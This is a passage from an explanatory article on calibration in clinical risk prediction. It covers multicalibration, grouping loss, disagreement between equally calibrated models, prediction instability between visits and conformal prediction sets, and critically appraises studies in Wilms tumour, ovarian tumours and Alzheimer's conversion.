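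Correcting a model many times with the same patients risks fitting noise, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use methods from differential privacy, which limit how much any one person's data can affect the result. The number of patients needed grows slowly with the number of groups but steeply as the groups get smaller. In their simplest bound, which they later improve, halving the size of the smallest group multiplies that number by 64. They also prove that multicalibration need not make a model less accurate overall.

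### A test in three clinical datasets

*In-Training Multicalibrated Survival Analysis for Healthcare via Constrained Optimization* (Suttaket and Kok, 2025) builds a similar requirement into training. Its method, GRADUATE, trains a neural network to predict survival curves and requires each group's average predicted curve to stay close to that group's Kaplan–Meier curve. If a group's average curve is too far off, the method increases the penalty for that group's error and continues training.

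The tests covered relapse of Wilms tumour (a childhood kidney cancer), death in a study of blood proteins, and eye complications of type 2 diabetes. The groups were based on characteristics such as age and sex, and on combinations of other variables. The table compares results for all test patients from the same network with and without the group requirements.

| | Wilms tumour | Blood proteins | Eye complications |
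|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in dataset | 4,028 | 7,874 | 4,374 |
| Groups, including everyone | 12 | 25 | 24 |
| ECE, network alone | 0.621 | 0.0048 | 0.358 |
| ECE, GRADUATE | 0.142 | 0.0018 | 0.082 |
| Concordance index, network alone | 0.684 | 0.934 | 0.715 |
| Concordance index, GRADUATE | 0.683 | 0.926 | 0.664 |

GRADUATE had a significantly lower ECE than the network alone in all 12 Wilms tumour groups, 15 of 25 groups in the blood protein data and 17 of 24 in the eye data. Its ECE was significantly higher in six groups in the blood protein data and four in the eye data. It also beat MCBoostSurv, which corrects a model after training, in most groups. But it ranked patients less well, especially for eye complications.

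These results are weaker evidence for multicalibration than they appear. The paper's "ECE" compares a group's average predicted survival curve with its observed one. A model could score 0 by giving every patient in a group that group's observed curve, so the measure tests mean calibration within groups and can miss errors at particular levels of risk. The significance tests compare training runs that started from different random settings, so they do not measure how the results would vary with other patients.

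The network alone was also a poor baseline. About 14% of the Wilms tumour patients had a recorded relapse, so always predicting no relapse would probably have given an ECE of 0.15 or less. GRADUATE's ECE of 0.142 is not much better, although a second version of the method reached 0.059.

### Different true risks behind the same prediction

Even a multicalibrated model can give the same prediction to patients whose true risks differ in ways that the chosen groups do not capture. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) studies this variation in risk, called the grouping loss. Its example is a calibrated model that assigns a 60% cancer risk to people from two subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and one in which only 20% do.

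The grouping loss is one of three parts of the expected Brier score:

Brier score = E[(p − c)²] + E[(c − q)²] + E[q(1 − q)]

Here p is the predicted risk, c is the event rate among all patients with that prediction, and q is a patient's true risk given the recorded characteristics. The first part is the squared calibration error, the second is the grouping loss, and the third is the irreducible loss, which remains even if every prediction equals the true risk. ECE measures only the gap between p and c.

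Suppose again that 1,000 patients all have a predicted risk of 0.20 and 200 of them have the event. Very different sets of true risks could produce this result.

| True risks | Calibration error | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 10% for half, 30% for half | 0 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 100% for 200 patients, 0% for 800 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

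No table of predictions and outcomes can distinguish these cases. Each patient either has the event or does not, and nobody can repeat the year to see how often the same patient would have it. Data from more patients makes the estimate of 20% more precise but does not show how the risk is distributed among them.

Splitting the patients by a recorded characteristic can reveal part of the spread. If the event rate is 10% in younger patients and 30% in older ones, the grouping loss is at least 0.01, and it may be higher because risks can also vary within each age group. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound this way, correcting for chance differences between the subgroups and for the extra spread from combining patients with different predictions in one bin. A strongly calibrated model, whose prediction matches the event rate for every combination of predictor values, would have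 neither grouping loss nor calibration error.

A patient's true risk depends on which of their characteristics are considered. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, argue that a truly individual risk does not exist, because every patient belongs to countless groups with different event rates. Adding a predictor changes the comparison group and therefore the risk. For example, Maria's risk among 67-year-olds with her cancer differs from her risk among those who also have her blood results.

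### Models that disagree about one patient

Two calibrated models can therefore give the same patient different risks. Suppose the event rate is 10% for younger patients with a normal blood marker, 30% for older patients with a raised marker, and 20% for the other two combinations, and that all four combinations are equally common. Model A uses only age and predicts 15% for younger patients and 25% for older ones. Model B uses only the marker and predicts 15% if it is normal and 25% if it is raised. Both models have an ECE of 0 and the same AUROC, but a younger patient with a raised marker gets 15% from A and 25% from B. With a treatment threshold of 20%, half of all patients would be treated under one model but not the other.

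*The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) describes a comparison of two models that predict death in intensive care. The models had similar calibration and discrimination in 11,320 patients, but their predictions for individual patients agreed poorly. In another comparison, of 491 women with a family history of breast cancer, two risk estimates had a correlation of only 0.55.

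Barreñada and colleagues measured how much a prediction depends on choices made during model development. They trained models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and applied them all to the same 100 women from Leuven. They combined 33 modelling approaches, six ways of defining measurements or handling missing data, and training data from three hospitals, which made 594 scenarios. They repeated each scenario with 100 random training samples, producing 59,400 models for each sample size.

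For each woman, they calculated the range containing the middle 95% of her predicted risks. They also counted how many models disagreed with the majority about whether her risk was at least 10%, a common threshold for this decision. The table gives averages over the 100 women. They drew the larger training samples from synthetic data based on real patients.

| Training patients | Range, same method | Range, all scenarios | Disagree with majority, same method | Disagree with majority, all scenarios |
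|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 points | 46 points | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 41 points | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 39 points | 1% | 11% |

With more training patients, models built by the same method came to give very similar predictions for the same patient, but models built in different ways did not. An ordinary confidence interval for one patient's risk reflects only the variation among models built by the same method, so it can be far too narrow. Calibration measures neither kind of variation, because it compares a single model's predictions with average outcomes.

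With 10,000 training patients, however, the models' estimated calibration index, where 0 is perfect, averaged 0.09 but varied from below 0.01 to 0.55. Some of the 39-point range therefore comes from models that fitted the Leuven patients badly. The intensive care comparison is better evidence that well-calibrated models can still disagree.

A model can improve decisions on average even if another equally useful model would advise some patients differently. Barreñada and colleagues recommend that doctors acknowledge this uncertainty when they discuss a predicted risk with a patient, but do not conclude that doctors should abandon such models.

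### Risks that jump between visits

A patient's predicted risk may rise or fall sharply between visits because their health has changed, as when Maria's fell from 35% to 15% after she responded to treatment. It can also shift sharply because of measurement error, and ECE may not reveal this.

Suppose half of 1,000 patients have a true risk of 35% and the other half 5%. A blood test puts a patient in the correct half five times out of six. The event rate is then 30% among patients with a high result and 10% among those with a low result. A model that predicts 30% for every patient with a high result and 10% for every patient with a low result has an ECE of 0.

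If the patients return a week later with no change in their health, and the test's errors are independent, about 28% of them will get a different result. Their predicted risk will change by 20 percentage points, but ECE will still be 0. ECE does not reflect these changes because it does not link a patient's predictions at different visits. A model that used both results would do better, since it would give patients with one high and one low result a risk of 20%.

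A new laboratory kit, a different scanner or another doctor reading the scan can have the same effect. Replacing the model between visits can also change a patient's predicted risk. In the ovarian tumour study, the 22-point range came from retraining the same kind of model on different samples of 400 patients. To find out how stable the predictions are, an analyst can repeat the measurements in patients whose condition has not changed and report how much their predicted risks vary.

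### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty by giving each patient a set of possible outcomes instead of a single risk. For a yes-or-no event, the set contains "event", "no event" or both. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Bondade, 2026) applied the method to 741 people with mild memory or thinking problems, 240 of whom developed dementia within four years.

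The method needs a group of patients with known outcomes who were not used to train the model. Each patient gets a score for how badly the prediction fitted the outcome. The score is the predicted risk if the patient stayed free of dementia, and 1 minus the predicted risk if the patient developed it. For each outcome, the analyst finds a cut-off that about 90% of the scores do not exceed. A new patient's set includes every outcome whose score does not exceed the cut-off for that outcome.

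Suppose the cut-offs are 0.45 for "no dementia" and 0.70 for "dementia". A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has scores of 0.20 for "no dementia" and 0.80 for "dementia", so the set contains only "no dementia". At a predicted risk of 40%, the scores are 0.40 and 0.60, and the set contains both outcomes.

If new patients come from the same population as those used to set the cut-offs, at least 90% of the prediction sets will contain the true outcome on average. This holds even for a poorly calibrated model, though a poor model may produce many sets that contain both outcomes. In Bondade's study, 90.4% of the sets contained the true outcome when each person's prediction came from a model trained without that person's data.

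Bondade also trained models on 330 people from an early phase of the research programme and applied them to 411 from later phases. Coverage was 96.9%, even though the coverage guarantee no longer applied because the share who developed dementia had fallen from 50.6% to 17.8%. But good coverage does not show that the predicted risks are right, and the calibration slope here was 2.06. Bondade calls the predictions overconfident, but a slope above 1 means that they varied too little between patients.

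High coverage also does not make the sets informative. A set with both outcomes is always correct, and 38.1% of the later group received one. Only 3.6%, or about 15 people, received a set containing "dementia" alone. About 73 people developed dementia, so at most about a fifth of them could have received a definite and correct warning.

The 90% coverage that Bondade describes as an individual-level guarantee is an average over patients, so it could be 99% for one kind of patient and 70% for another. In the later group, coverage was similar for men (96.5%) and women (96.8%) but ranged from 77% to 100% among the ten largest sites. The site with the lowest coverage had only 13 people, so its figure may be due to chance. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that guarantees for each individual are impossible in general.

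A prediction set describes the outcome rather than the patient's risk, so a set containing only "no dementia" does not mean that the risk is below 10%. If a model runs at every visit, cut-offs set using first visits may not give 90% coverage later, because the patients who return are a different population. The analyst would need to set and test the cut-offs separately for each visit.
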